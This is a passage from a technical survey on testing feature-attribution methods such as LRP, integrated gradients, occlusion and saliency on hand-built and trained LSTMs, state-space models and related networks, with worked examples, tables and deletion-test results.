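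In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain how the words of a prompt affect the probability of a fixed response. Their reference run replaces the words under study with an end-of-sequence token. They then pass credit backward through each memory update to the earlier state, the key, the value, and the retention and write gates, so a token can get credit for causing forgetting. They applied the method to Qwen3.5-9B, which combines recurrent and attention layers.

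With the end-of-sequence token as the reference, the eraser gets credit only if it clears more of the memory than that token would in its place. A model may well have learned to clear its memory at the end of a sequence. If so, the erasure would occur in both runs, and the eraser's score would be close to zero.

The two methods also carry credit through time differently. Kakati and Puhan average the actual and reference forget factors at each step and multiply the averages. Liang and colleagues work back through the whole memory once with the actual values and once with the reference values, then average the results. For a plain memory with a forget factor of 0.9 in the actual run and 0.99 in the reference run, the first method carries 0.3 percent of an input's credit across 100 steps and the second carries 18 percent. The memory keeps 0.003 percent of the input in the actual run. Both methods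 give correct totals because the forget factors get offsetting credit, but how quickly old inputs seem to fade depends largely on the method.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studied models that combine attention layers with Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2 recurrent layers. It found that the recurrent layers build the query, and the attention layers use it to look up information from earlier tokens. A token can therefore matter by shaping a query even if none of its content appears in the answer. Some versions of LRP treat the attention weights as constants, so they would give the token no credit for shaping the query, just as freezing a forget factor removes the credit for erasing.

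## Tests on LSTMs built by hand

When a method gives a strange attribution for a trained network, the method may be wrong, or the network may really work that way. To remove this doubt, Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set every weight of four LSTMs by hand, and so knew exactly how each one reached its answer. Hao then tested five methods on them: occlusion, saliency (the gradient alone), gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP.

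### Three tasks and four networks

The inputs are short strings. Each symbol enters the network as a one-hot vector, and the symbol's score is the sum of the scores of the vector's entries.

In the counting task, the network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. It needs only one unit. All gates stay open, each a adds a fixed amount to the state, and each b subtracts the same amount. Hao expected a and b to receive scores of about equal size and opposite sign.

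In the subsequence task, the network decides whether a string of a's, b's, c's and d's contains ab, bc, cd or dc, where other symbols may stand between the two letters. Hao expected a nonzero score for every symbol that belongs to such a pair and for no other symbol. Two networks solve this task:

- The counter network has seven counters. Four count the letters, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair with an earlier letter. An input gate guards each of these three, so the network counts a b, for example, only if it has already seen an a.
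- The automaton network imitates a finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a few states and moves between them as it reads symbols. It has one unit for each combination of state and latest symbol. The forget gate clears the memory at every step, so the old state can influence the new one only through the input gates.

In the bracket task, the network reads an unfinished string of round and square brackets and predicts the closing bracket that must come next. It keeps the open brackets in a stack, a list from which it removes the newest item first. Hao expected the last unclosed bracket to get the largest score.

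All four networks solve their tasks perfectly.

### The counter on two short strings

With Hao's weights, each a adds $\tanh(0.5)=0.462$ to the counter's state and each b subtracts it. The score for "more a's" is the tanh of the final state. After aab the state has gone through 0.462, 0.924 and 0.462, and the output is 0.432. After aba it has gone through 0.462, 0 and 0.462, and the output is the same. The five methods give these scores, in the order of the symbols:

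| Method | aab | aba |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.43, 0.43, −0.30 | 0.43, −0.30, 0.43 |
| Saliency | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32, 0.32, −0.32 | 0.32, −0.32, 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43, 0.43, −0.43 | 0.43, −0.43, 0.43 |
| LRP | 0.43, 0.43, −0.43 | 0, 0, 0.43 |

Gradient × input and integrated gradients behave as expected. Saliency fails because, at every position, the gradient for "this is an a" is the exact opposite of the gradient for "this is a b", so the two entries sum to zero. This failure is unrelated to saturation.

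LRP fails on aba because the counts cancel. After ab the state is exactly zero, so it contributes nothing to the next sum and gets no relevance to pass back. Hao tested this by opening the gates less fully. Each gate equals $\sigma(m)$, and a smaller $m$ makes the memory leak a little, so the state after equal numbers of a's and b's is no longer exactly zero. On 1,000 random strings that each began with at least one such balanced stretch, the results were:

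| $m$ | Gate value | State after a balanced stretch | Correct answers | Blank LRP scores for the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.0087 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.0013 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 0.999 | −0.00049 | 100% | 22.0% |
| 8 | 1.000 | −0.00018 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 1.000 | −0.000025 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 1.000 | −0.0000033 | 100% | 99.8% |

Hao lists this as a problem of saturation, but LRP takes no gradient here, so the flat sigmoid does no harm by itself. The open gates matter because they make the cancellation exact. LRP divides by the state plus a stabilizing term, which Hao set to 0.001. If $c_2$ is the state after ab, the first a in aba gets roughly

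$$
0.43\cdot\frac{|c_2|}{|c_2|+0.001}.
$$

This comes to nearly 0.4 at $m=4$ and about 0.001 at $m=12$, where the stabilizing term absorbs almost everything. Hao attributes the blanks to values being rounded to zero. Rounding probably also contributes, since the formula alone leaves a small score.

### Saturation in the subsequence counter

On the seven-counter network, every method except saliency assigns zero to symbols outside the pairs. LRP also assigns zero to the first symbol of a pair, because Hao used the signal-take-all rule, which assigns no relevance to gates. In *acb*, for example, the *a* affects the answer only by opening the input gate for the *b*. Desaturating the gate would not change LRP's score for the *a*.

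The string aacb shows two other causes of zero scores, redundancy and saturation. Occlusion gives both a's zero because either one is enough to open the gate. Gradient × input gives them zero because the gate saturates. The gate is $\sigma(100h-50)$, where $h$ is the output of the a counter. One a gives $h=0.54$ and a gate of 0.982, which still has some slope. Two a's give $h=0.84$, which puts the gate so close to 1 that its gradient is practically zero.

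Gradient × input therefore owes its good result on single a's to a lucky setting. The network scales its inputs by a constant $u$, which Hao set to 0.7 and then varied on the string accb. The outputs below are Hao's, and the scores follow from the published weights:

| $u$ | Output | Gradient × input: a | Gradient × input: b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.151 | 3.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.533 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
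| 0.8 | 0.581 | 0.004 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.642 | 0.000 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.761 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At $u=0.6$ the gate is only 28 percent open, and the network's output for this string is wrong. From $u=0.7$ on the output is correct, but the score of the "a" drops sharply as soon as the gate saturates. By $u=8$ the tanh that produces the signal is flat too, and the heatmap is blank.

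Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at $u=64$, so Hao judged it much more resistant to saturation. But its heatmaps for $u=8$, 16 and 64 looked different, even though the three networks give the same answers and their counter steps differ by less than 0.001. Hao concluded that implementation invariance does not hold in practice. The three functions are not strictly equal, so this does not contradict the theorem, but a user would expect nearly equal explanations.

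The weights point to a simpler cause. In this network $u$ does nothing except multiply the input, so the output is $F(ux)$ for one fixed function $F$. Substituting $s=\alpha u$ in the integral gives

$$
\phi_i = x_i\int_0^u \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(s\,x)\,ds .
$$

Beyond $s=8$ the function is flat, and the rest of the integral adds practically nothing. Exact integrated gradients therefore gives the same scores for all three networks, about 0.50 for the a and 0.27 for the b. Only the numerical approximation can make them differ. For example, an average over 50 evenly spaced points, each at the end of its step, gives:

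| $u$ | Score of a | Score of b | Sum | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 1.38 | 0.32 | 1.70 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

The gate opens in a narrow stretch around $s=0.62$. At $u=64$, this stretch is the first one percent of the path, and all 50 points lie beyond it. The user can detect the resulting error without knowing the mechanism, because the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

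### The automaton and the stack

On the automaton network, saliency, gradient × input and LRP give a score only to the last symbol. All earlier symbols act through the input gates. Saliency and gradient × input miss the earlier symbols because those gates are saturated, and LRP's signal-take-all rule gives gates no relevance whether or not they are saturated.

Occlusion also fails here. Replacing a symbol with zeros empties the memory, and this network treats an empty memory as the start of the string. In acb, blanking the c erases the a from memory, so the irrelevant c gets a nonzero score. Occlusion correctly measures the effect of a zero vector, but no real string contains one. Hao could not find a pattern in the scores from integrated gradients.

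On the stack network, saliency, gradient × input and integrated gradients all give zero everywhere. Hao attributes this to saturation, because the value written to the top of the stack is the tanh of a very large number. Saturation fully explains the zeros from the first two methods, but not those from integrated gradients, whose exact attributions must satisfy completeness. If the last open bracket is "(", the score for ")" is $\tanh(1)=0.76$, and on an all-zero input it is 0, so the exact attributions must sum to 0.76. The zeros therefore mean that the sum used to approximate the integral missed the points where the output changes. Even the exact attributions may not single out the right bracket, since completeness only fixes their total.

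LRP does best on this network. It passes relevance through a tanh unchanged, so saturation does not block it, and it highlights the matching bracket. When that bracket is not the last symbol, the other unclosed brackets also get scores, which shrink with depth in the stack because they reflect the powers of two the network uses to weight the stored brackets and find the top item. Occlusion finds the matching bracket only sometimes.

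### The ablation test

Hao also compared the methods numerically on the subsequence task. Starting from a string with at least one of the four pairs, the test removes the symbol with the highest score, computes new scores, and repeats this until no pair is left. A good method needs few removals. Unlike in a natural sentence, removing symbols here always leaves a valid input. The table gives the average percentage of the string removed, over 100 random strings, with standard deviations:

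| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 ± 12.2 | 52.6 ± 11.7 |
| Saliency | 97.8 ± 1.1 | 96.0 ± 2.5 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 ± 14.4 | 96.0 ± 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 ± 7.6 | 94.9 ± 2.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 ± 12.7 | 96.0 ± 2.5 |
| Random order | 96.1 ± 2.5 | 96.1 ± 2.5 |
| Best possible | 42.7 ± 3.8 | 42.7 ± 3.8 |

Integrated gradients comes close to the optimum on the counters but is barely better than chance on the automaton, although the two networks classify every string the same way. The three results of 96.0 are identical because a method that scores only the last symbol strips the string from the end. Occlusion is the only method that helps on both networks. Its odd restarts evidently do it little harm, perhaps because it still finds many symbols whose removal matters.

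### Which heatmap is the right one

Knowing how a network works does not determine what its attribution scores should be. Hao bases the expected scores on the tasks, and they are the same for the two subsequence networks even though those networks work differently inside. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue more generally, in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, that common ways of evaluating attributions rest on overlooked errors of logic.

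The redundant a's in aacb are the clearest case. Hao counts their zero scores as a failure, but zero correctly measures what would change if one a were missing. The Shapley value instead divides credit for the output among the inputs. For an output that is 1 when the b and at least one a are present, it gives two thirds to the b and one sixth to each a, which fits the expected heatmap.

LRP's zeros on aba are harder to defend, because deleting the first a would change the answer, even though the first two symbols leave nothing in the memory. LRP's scores also depend on the order of the symbols, although the network's output does not.

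The expectation for brackets is also incomplete. After "([]", the next bracket must be ")". The "]" matters because it removed the "[" from the stack, and without it the answer would be "]". An explanation that highlights only the "(" leaves out that removal, much as freezing the parameters leaves out a token that clears the memory.

Other failures are hard to excuse under any interpretation. "Nothing mattered" is not a correct answer to any sensible question about the stack network, nor is "only the last symbol mattered" a correct answer to one about the automaton.

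### Later networks of this kind

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set by hand the weights of image networks that count pixels of given colours. One has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed their test when the baseline was the true background colour, a dark grey, and failed when it was black, the usual default. They also built a version that responds erratically to colours outside its data, as a trained network might. On that version, the correlation between a common deletion test's ranking of attribution methods and the true ranking fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

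The newest work is on graph networks for molecules, where each message between atoms is a product of three factors and so acts much like a gated signal. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 such networks, each detecting one chemical group, which made no errors when tested on millions of molecules. With a readout that is flat once the group is present, saliency and gradient × input failed. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 groups, but for one of the others it ranked them incorrectly in about 15 percent of molecules.

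Matuszek and colleagues traced that error to the path. In one molecule, a nitrogen atom has four carbon neighbours, and a hidden unit computes $\text{ReLU}(4\alpha^3-3)$ when all inputs are scaled to a fraction $\alpha$ of full strength. Three neighbours are enough to cancel the bias at full strength, but near the end of the path every neighbour still increases the unit's output, including a carbon outside the group. That carbon receives credit from about 96 percent of full strength onward, and so ranks above some atoms in the group.

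They then added redundant calculations on neighbouring atoms to one network without changing its predictions on any ordinary molecule. Integrated gradients now spread its scores over the neighbours. This supports Hao's point about implementation better than the $u$ sweep does, because it shows that two networks can give the same outputs on every real input, differ on the partial inputs along the path, and get different explanations without any numerical error.

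Literature searches found no attribution test on a hand-built state-space model, although suitable networks exist. In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) construct a two-layer model that remembers the last bit after a "write" instruction and ignores bits after an "ignore" instruction. The instruction sets the forget factor to 0 or 1. Freezing that factor would give all the credit to the stored bit and none to the instruction, so this network would test the frozen methods directly. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) contains another construction, with gates that either keep or clear the memory. Both constructions are parts of proofs about what such models can compute.

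Building these networks no longer takes much human work. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to construct networks to a given specification. It succeeded in all 85 test cases in which correctness depends only on the specification and the weights. These included a recurrent network that follows a program for 100,000 steps. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) suggests using such networks to test interpretability methods, since the model describes each unit before setting the weights.

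### From existence to frequency

Zhang and colleagues explain that a method's failure on one network refutes the claim that it works for a whole class of networks. Passing a test proves little, because the method may fail on another network. Matuszek and colleagues likewise leave open how often the failures they describe occur in trained networks.

Training an LSTM seems more likely to produce something like Hao's counters than something like the stack, where the gradient methods did worst, but the evidence is indirect. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) found that trained LSTMs learn to use their states as counters, though imperfectly. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), an LSTM with one unit learned to check brackets of one type perfectly, but every recurrent network tested failed with two types.

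Saturated gates also occur outside toy tasks. According to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), the gates of LSTM language models trained on ordinary text cluster tightly around discrete values. The gates need not be as extreme as Hao's, which used $m=50$. At $m=7$, the counting network already answered every test string correctly, and LRP left the balanced stretch blank in 22 percent of cases.

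Training a network on a task with a known rule gives more realistic weights but less certainty about the mechanism. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, call such networks grey boxes, as opposed to Hao's glass boxes. In one example of this uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues trained an image network on data in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label, and it reached 100 percent accuracy while ignoring the objects at the centre.

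## Tests on trained networks with a known answer

The tests in this section use networks trained on tasks where the inputs that determine the correct answer are known. They score an attribution method by whether it picks out those inputs. This assumes that the network uses them. High accuracy supports that assumption, but less strongly when there are more other ways to get the right answer.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

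Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, chose an arithmetic task that leaves a network few alternatives. At each step, an LSTM reads two entries, one of which is always zero. Two numbers, at random positions, stand in the upper entry, and all the others stand in the lower one. A short sequence might look like this, with one column per step:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.7 & 0 & 0 & 0.9 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0 & 0.8 & 0.5 & 0 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix}
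$$

The network has to output the sum of the two upper numbers (here 1.6) or, in the other version of the task, their difference (here −0.2). Arras and colleagues did not include separate markers for the relevant numbers because they considered it unclear how much credit a marker should get. The test therefore checks only the credit for content and avoids the dispute over credit for controls.

They trained 50 LSTMs for each version, each with one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters, until the mean squared error was below 0.0001. The training sequences had 4 to 10 steps and the test sequences 13 or 14. A good method should give each relevant number a score that correlates with its value. The table shows this correlation in percent, averaged over the 50 networks. The ideal is 100 everywhere except for the second number in subtraction, where it is −100. The last column shows the percentage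 of the total absolute score that falls on the two relevant numbers in subtraction. If the scores were spread evenly over the sequence, this would be about 15 percent.

| Method | Addition: first number | Addition: second number | Subtraction: first number | Subtraction: second number | Share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
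| LRP, signal-take-all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, half rule | 29.0 | 51.5 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, absolute-value rule | 7.0 | 12.4 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, proportional rule | 0.8 | 10.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

Four methods are almost perfect on addition, but only gradient × input and signal-take-all remain reliable on subtraction. In the addition task, a number counts the same wherever it stands, so a cell can hold its gates constant and sum the upper entries. In the subtraction task, the same number must raise the output if it comes first and lower it if it comes second. Fixed input weights cannot do that, so the LSTM needs its gates to make a number's effect depend on what the memory already holds.

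Plain gradients pass this test, even though it depends on gates, because the output is linear in the two numbers as long as their positions stay the same. If the network computes $n_a-n_b$ for all values near the actual ones, its derivatives are 1 and −1, and gradient × input gives $n_a$ and $-n_b$ however the network computes the difference. The gates have to respond to the numbers' positions, and a small change in a number's size does not alter those. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence for gradient × input on tasks where an input matters because it opens or closes a gate. Arras and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient.

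They suspect that occlusion fails because every training example had two relevant numbers and the networks respond unpredictably when one is missing. That can't be the whole explanation, since about three quarters of occlusion's scores fall on irrelevant numbers, and zeroing one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. Zeroing any number also produces a step with two zeros, which never occurs in the training data because every number there is at least 0.5 in size. This probably disturbs the networks more than a missing relevant number does.

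They suspect that contextual decomposition fails because the gates are saturated, which would make its way of splitting them inaccurate. Its correlation for the first number in subtraction has a standard deviation of 39 points across the 50 networks, so how badly it fails depends on the weights each network learned.

The half rule's poor result on addition follows largely from the chain of forget gates discussed earlier, which leaves a number read $d$ steps before the end only $2^{-d}$ of its relevance. The number's score then depends on its position as well as its value. The numbers in the addition task average zero and do not depend on position, so the correlation between score and value would be

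$$
\frac{\mathbb{E}[2^{-d}]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[4^{-d}]}} .
$$

With random positions in sequences of 13 or 14 steps, halving at the forget gates would give about 33 percent for the first number and 62 percent for the second. The measured values are 29 and 51 percent, so the halving can account for most of the failure.

Arras and colleagues also measured how far the sum of the two numbers' scores was from the output. On addition, the half rule had a mean squared error of 1.1, which is hardly better than the 1.17 it would be if both numbers had a score of zero. Signal-take-all had an error of 0.000002.

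The good result for signal-take-all may not extend to larger networks. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, which reports the same experiment, Arras and colleagues note that the rule's scores get worse on these tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells. They suspect that such networks also use gates to store the numbers. Signal-take-all misses anything stored this way because it gives gates no credit. The same can happen on addition if all the numbers are positive, perhaps because a sigmoid gate can represent a positive number directly by its value.

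Signal-take-all also failed in a small game where an agent moves along a line and picks up coins, which earn a reward only after it has found a moneybag. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM without forget and output gates to predict the total reward. The network stored whether the agent had the moneybag and used this to open the input gate of a coin counter. In the episodes they show, signal-take-all assigned no relevance to the moneybag, while the half and proportional rules did assign it some. On the addition task, the half rule lost relevance at every step, but it could not do so here because this network had no forget gates.

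### Finding the right words

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, built known-answer tests for text. To make the hybrid documents, they split documents from a test set into sentences, shuffled the sentences, and joined them ten at a time. A trained network then classified each hybrid document. An attribution method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest comes from an original document of the predicted class. They used two collections, one of posts from 20 internet newsgroups and one of positive and negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses.

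The agreement test uses unaltered sentences from Wikipedia. The network reads everything before a verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the subject is "link", although "editor" is closer to the verb. To score a hit, the explanation method must rank the subject highest. LSTMs predict the number correctly more than 99 percent of the time, so they must usually handle such distances between subject and verb.

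Poerner and colleagues compared LSTMs with GRUs, which have fewer gates and no separate memory cell. Their version of LRP treats the gates as fixed weights, which amounts to signal-take-all. They computed integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline and 50 points. The table gives the percentage of hits. The middle columns use an existing set of medical and electronics posts in which a person had marked the relevant words.

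| Method | Hybrid newsgroup posts: GRU | Hybrid newsgroup posts: LSTM | Human-marked words: GRU | Human-marked words: LSTM | Subject of the verb: GRU | Subject of the verb: LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 79 | 59 | 80 | 14 | 81 | 73 |
| Integrated gradients | 81 | 60 | 82 | 21 | 90 | 78 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 82 | 79 | 85 | 74 | 90 | 86 |
| Occlusion of one word | 78 | 60 | 77 | 19 | 91 | 86 |
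| Random word | 20 | 22 | 9 | 6 | 27 | 27 |

Integrated gradients and LRP differ little on the GRU, but on the LSTM, LRP leads by 19 points on hybrid posts and by 8 points on agreement. Gradient × input finds the subject in 73 percent of cases on the LSTM, only slightly better than the 66 percent from always choosing the word directly before the verb. The Yelp reviews separate the methods less well because a random word already scores 70 percent, but the order on the LSTM is the same, with 81 percent for gradient × input, 85 for integrated gradients and 91 for LRP.

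Poerner and colleagues attributed the gradient's weakness on newsgroup posts to saturation, because an LSTM's memory can grow far into the flat part of the tanh that follows it, whereas a GRU's state stays between −1 and 1. They expected integrated gradients to fix this, but on the LSTM it scored only one point higher. They suggest that 50 interpolation points may be too few. This is plausible, because in Hao's networks such a sum could easily miss the short stretch in which the output changes. It's also possible that the integral was accurate but integrating along the straight path credited the wrong words. Checking whether the scores sum to the change in output, a property called completeness, would help distinguish these explanations, because only a poor approximation would fail that check.

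The two text tests measure different abilities. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, fits a linear model to the network's outputs for short pieces of the text. It did best on the hybrid posts, with 83 percent on the LSTM, but found the subject in only 67 percent of sentences. Its pieces were at most six words long, so it could not detect longer connections. LRP is a better general choice because it came close to the top on both tests.

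These tests can count a correct explanation as a mistake. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network can learn to associate the name with electronics. LRP highlighted the name in one post, but the person marking relevant words did not mark it. In "few if any events in history", "few" is good evidence for a plural verb even though the subject is "events". A positive review can also contain a negative sentence.

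Poerner and colleagues argue that such errors make the absolute percentages unreliable but still allow comparisons between methods. That is reasonable if the errors affect all methods about equally, but less so if one method is better at finding unexpected clues, because the test would count those successes as failures. Unexpected clues probably don't explain why gradient × input scored only 14 percent on the human-marked posts. On the same LSTM, LRP ranked a marked word highest in 74 percent of cases, which would be unlikely if the network had ignored those words.

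### Time series with a known signal

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated artificial series with 50 features and 50 time steps. They started from noise and, in most of the datasets, added a constant to a chosen block of inputs for one class and subtracted it for the other. The position of the block is the known answer. They varied the block's size, shape and position, and used seven kinds of noise, which gave 70 datasets. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95 percent.

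To evaluate a method, they replaced the inputs it ranked highest with new noise from the same process. The altered series still resembled the training data, unlike the series with zeroed steps in the arithmetic task. They measured precision, the share of the selected inputs' total score that belongs to informative inputs, and recall, the share of all informative inputs' total score that belongs to selected inputs.

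The type of network mattered more than the attribution method. On LSTMs, removing the highest-ranked inputs reduced accuracy about as much as removing inputs at random. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) gives average figures for ten datasets from this benchmark. The table shows the figures for ordinarily trained networks minus the result of a random ranking, so zero means no better than chance. "Gradient" means the gradient alone.

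| Network | Precision: gradient | Precision: integrated gradients | Recall: gradient | Recall: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.083 | −0.017 | 0.062 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.075 | 0.185 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.106 | 0.233 | 0.125 | 0.191 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | 0.061 | 0.102 | 0.182 |

The LSTM has the lowest value in every column. An LSTM with input-cell attention scores much higher. It receives a weighted mixture of current and earlier inputs at each step, which gives the gradient a short route back to early inputs. This suggests that the long route through the memory causes much of the LSTM's low values, but the network with attention has different learned weights and may rely on other inputs. The gradient also has negative precision on the transformer, which has no recurrent memory.

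Vanishing gradients can't fully explain the LSTM's results either. In the 2020 benchmark, Ismail and colleagues also tested methods that use no gradients, including occlusion and an approximation of the Shapley value, and these were not clearly better than random on the LSTM. One possible reason is that a network can solve the task without using most of the informative inputs. In the datasets with large blocks, over 35 percent of the 2,500 inputs (at least 875) carry the signal. If each of these inputs has independent noise of variance 1 and the signal shifts it up or down by 1, a network that takes the sign of the sum of $k$ informative inputs is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{k})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $k=3$ this is 95.8 percent.

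A network could therefore pass the accuracy threshold using only three of the 875 informative inputs, and a perfect explanation of it would highlight only those three. A network that used all 875 would barely change its output if any one were removed. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not need every informative input, which is why they also measured the drop in accuracy. Low precision is stronger evidence against an explanation than low recall, because inputs outside the block contain no information about the class. But a network's output can still change with inputs that do not help it, and a gradient measures that change.

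An earlier study shows why accuracy has to accompany such results. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, placed the informative block early, in the middle or late in a series of 100 steps, and compared the LSTM's gradient map with the input:

| Position of the block | Accuracy of the LSTM | Overlap of map and input |
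|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 |

With the early block, the LSTM did little better than guessing, so a map that leaves the block blank may be correct. The middle block is more informative because the network evidently used information from those steps, and the map still did not show this. The overlap measure somewhat exaggerates the failure because it compares the size of the scores with the size of the inputs. Unless the scores are rescaled first, a map with small values gets a low result even if it highlights the right places.

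The same study derives how the gradient fades from the LSTM's equations, but it overstates the fading because it multiplies the gradient by the output gate and the slope of the tanh at every step. On the direct route through the memory, only the forget gate applies at every step, and the other two factors apply once, at the final output.

Ismail and colleagues found similar behaviour on real data. They trained LSTMs to recognize which task a person was performing in a brain scanner, using recordings in which a rest period followed the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so it contained no usable information. But more than 70 percent of the inputs that the LSTM's gradient map ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 percent, while removing the top tenth chosen from the network with input-cell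 attention lowered it by 6 percent. The LSTM therefore depended more on inputs that its gradient map had ranked lower. This is better evidence against the gradient than the results on artificial blocks, because removing inputs tests whether the network used them.

### A passkey in a long text

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran a needle-in-a-haystack test on a Mamba model, a selective state-space model, with 2.8 billion parameters and training to follow instructions. They hid a passkey among repeated sentences such as "The grass is green" and asked the model to complete the phrase "The passkey is". They used texts of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and placed the passkey at one of eleven depths.

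A passkey retrieval test normally checks only whether the model returns the right key. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues added a measure called explanation-based retrieval accuracy. They explained the generated token with their version of LRP, which freezes the parameters that control the memory. They then checked whether the two tokens with the highest relevance included the position of the passkey. They used two because the token just before the generated one usually ranked first and the evidence for the passkey second.

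They report that the method accurately located the passkey, and conclude that the model retrieved it from the relevant part of the text. This is encouraging, since the key could be up to about two thousand tokens away. But they ran no other attribution method on this test, so it does not show that freezing the parameters was necessary. The task also suits a frozen method, because the model has to carry content from one place to another and no token is known to erase or protect the memory.

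In one example, the text contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300", and the passkey was also 6300. After producing the 6, the model correctly produced 300, but the explanation pointed to the room number. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues interpret this as a right answer based on the wrong evidence, which retrieval accuracy alone would have missed. They may well be right, but the measure depends on both the model and the explanation, so the explanation could be wrong instead. Changing the room number while leaving the passkey alone would show whether the model had used the room number.

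## Deletion tests on trained models

For most trained networks, nobody knows the correct explanation of a prediction. A deletion test can still compare attribution methods, because it checks their scores against the network's behaviour. The tester removes inputs in order of score and records how the output changes. If a method has found the inputs that support a prediction, removing those first should quickly lower the output, and removing the lowest-ranked inputs first should leave it high for longer.

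### How the score works

Plot the output for one class against the fraction of inputs removed, and let $A$ be the area under that curve. A common score is the difference between the areas for the two orders of removal:

$$
\Delta = A_{\text{lowest first}} - A_{\text{highest first}} .
$$

Suppose three words contribute 3, 1 and −2 to an output that adds them up, and a method scores them correctly.

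| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score first: 3, 1, −2 | 2, −1, −2, 0 | −0.67 |
| Lowest score first: −2, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 3, 0 | 2.67 |

The score is 3.33. A random order scores zero on average, because its reverse is equally likely. A negative score means the ranking is worse than random. Ranking the words by the size of their contributions and ignoring the signs would have given a score of 1.33. The test therefore puts methods that cannot assign negative contributions at a disadvantage.

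Deletion tests use only the order of the attribution scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the result, so a method can violate conservation badly and still do well. The result has the same unit as the model's output, so results from different models or datasets are not comparable.

### Removing words from an LSTM's input

Arras and colleagues ran a deletion test on an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The network reads each sentence in both directions and classifies 46.3 percent of sentences correctly. They used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, scored every word for its effect on the true class, and deleted up to three words per sentence.

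They measured changes in accuracy rather than the difference between areas. For sentences the LSTM had classified correctly, they removed the highest-scoring words first and measured how far accuracy fell. For misclassified sentences, they removed the lowest-scoring words first and measured how far accuracy rose. They then rescaled both changes so that random removal counts as 0 and occlusion, measured by the change in the class's probability, counts as 100.

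| Method | Highest first, correct sentences | Lowest first, misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, change in class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional rule | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute-value rule | −1 | −1 |
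| LRP, half rule | −3 | 3 |

Signal-take-all almost matches occlusion on correct sentences and needs far less computation. The half rule is no better than chance. Gradient × input was nearly perfect on addition and subtraction, but here it does only two thirds as well as occlusion. This supports the earlier suspicion that the arithmetic tasks were too easy for it.

The squared gradient does worse than chance on misclassified sentences because it has no negative scores. It ranks words that hardly matter, such as "the", lowest, rather than words that are evidence against the true class.

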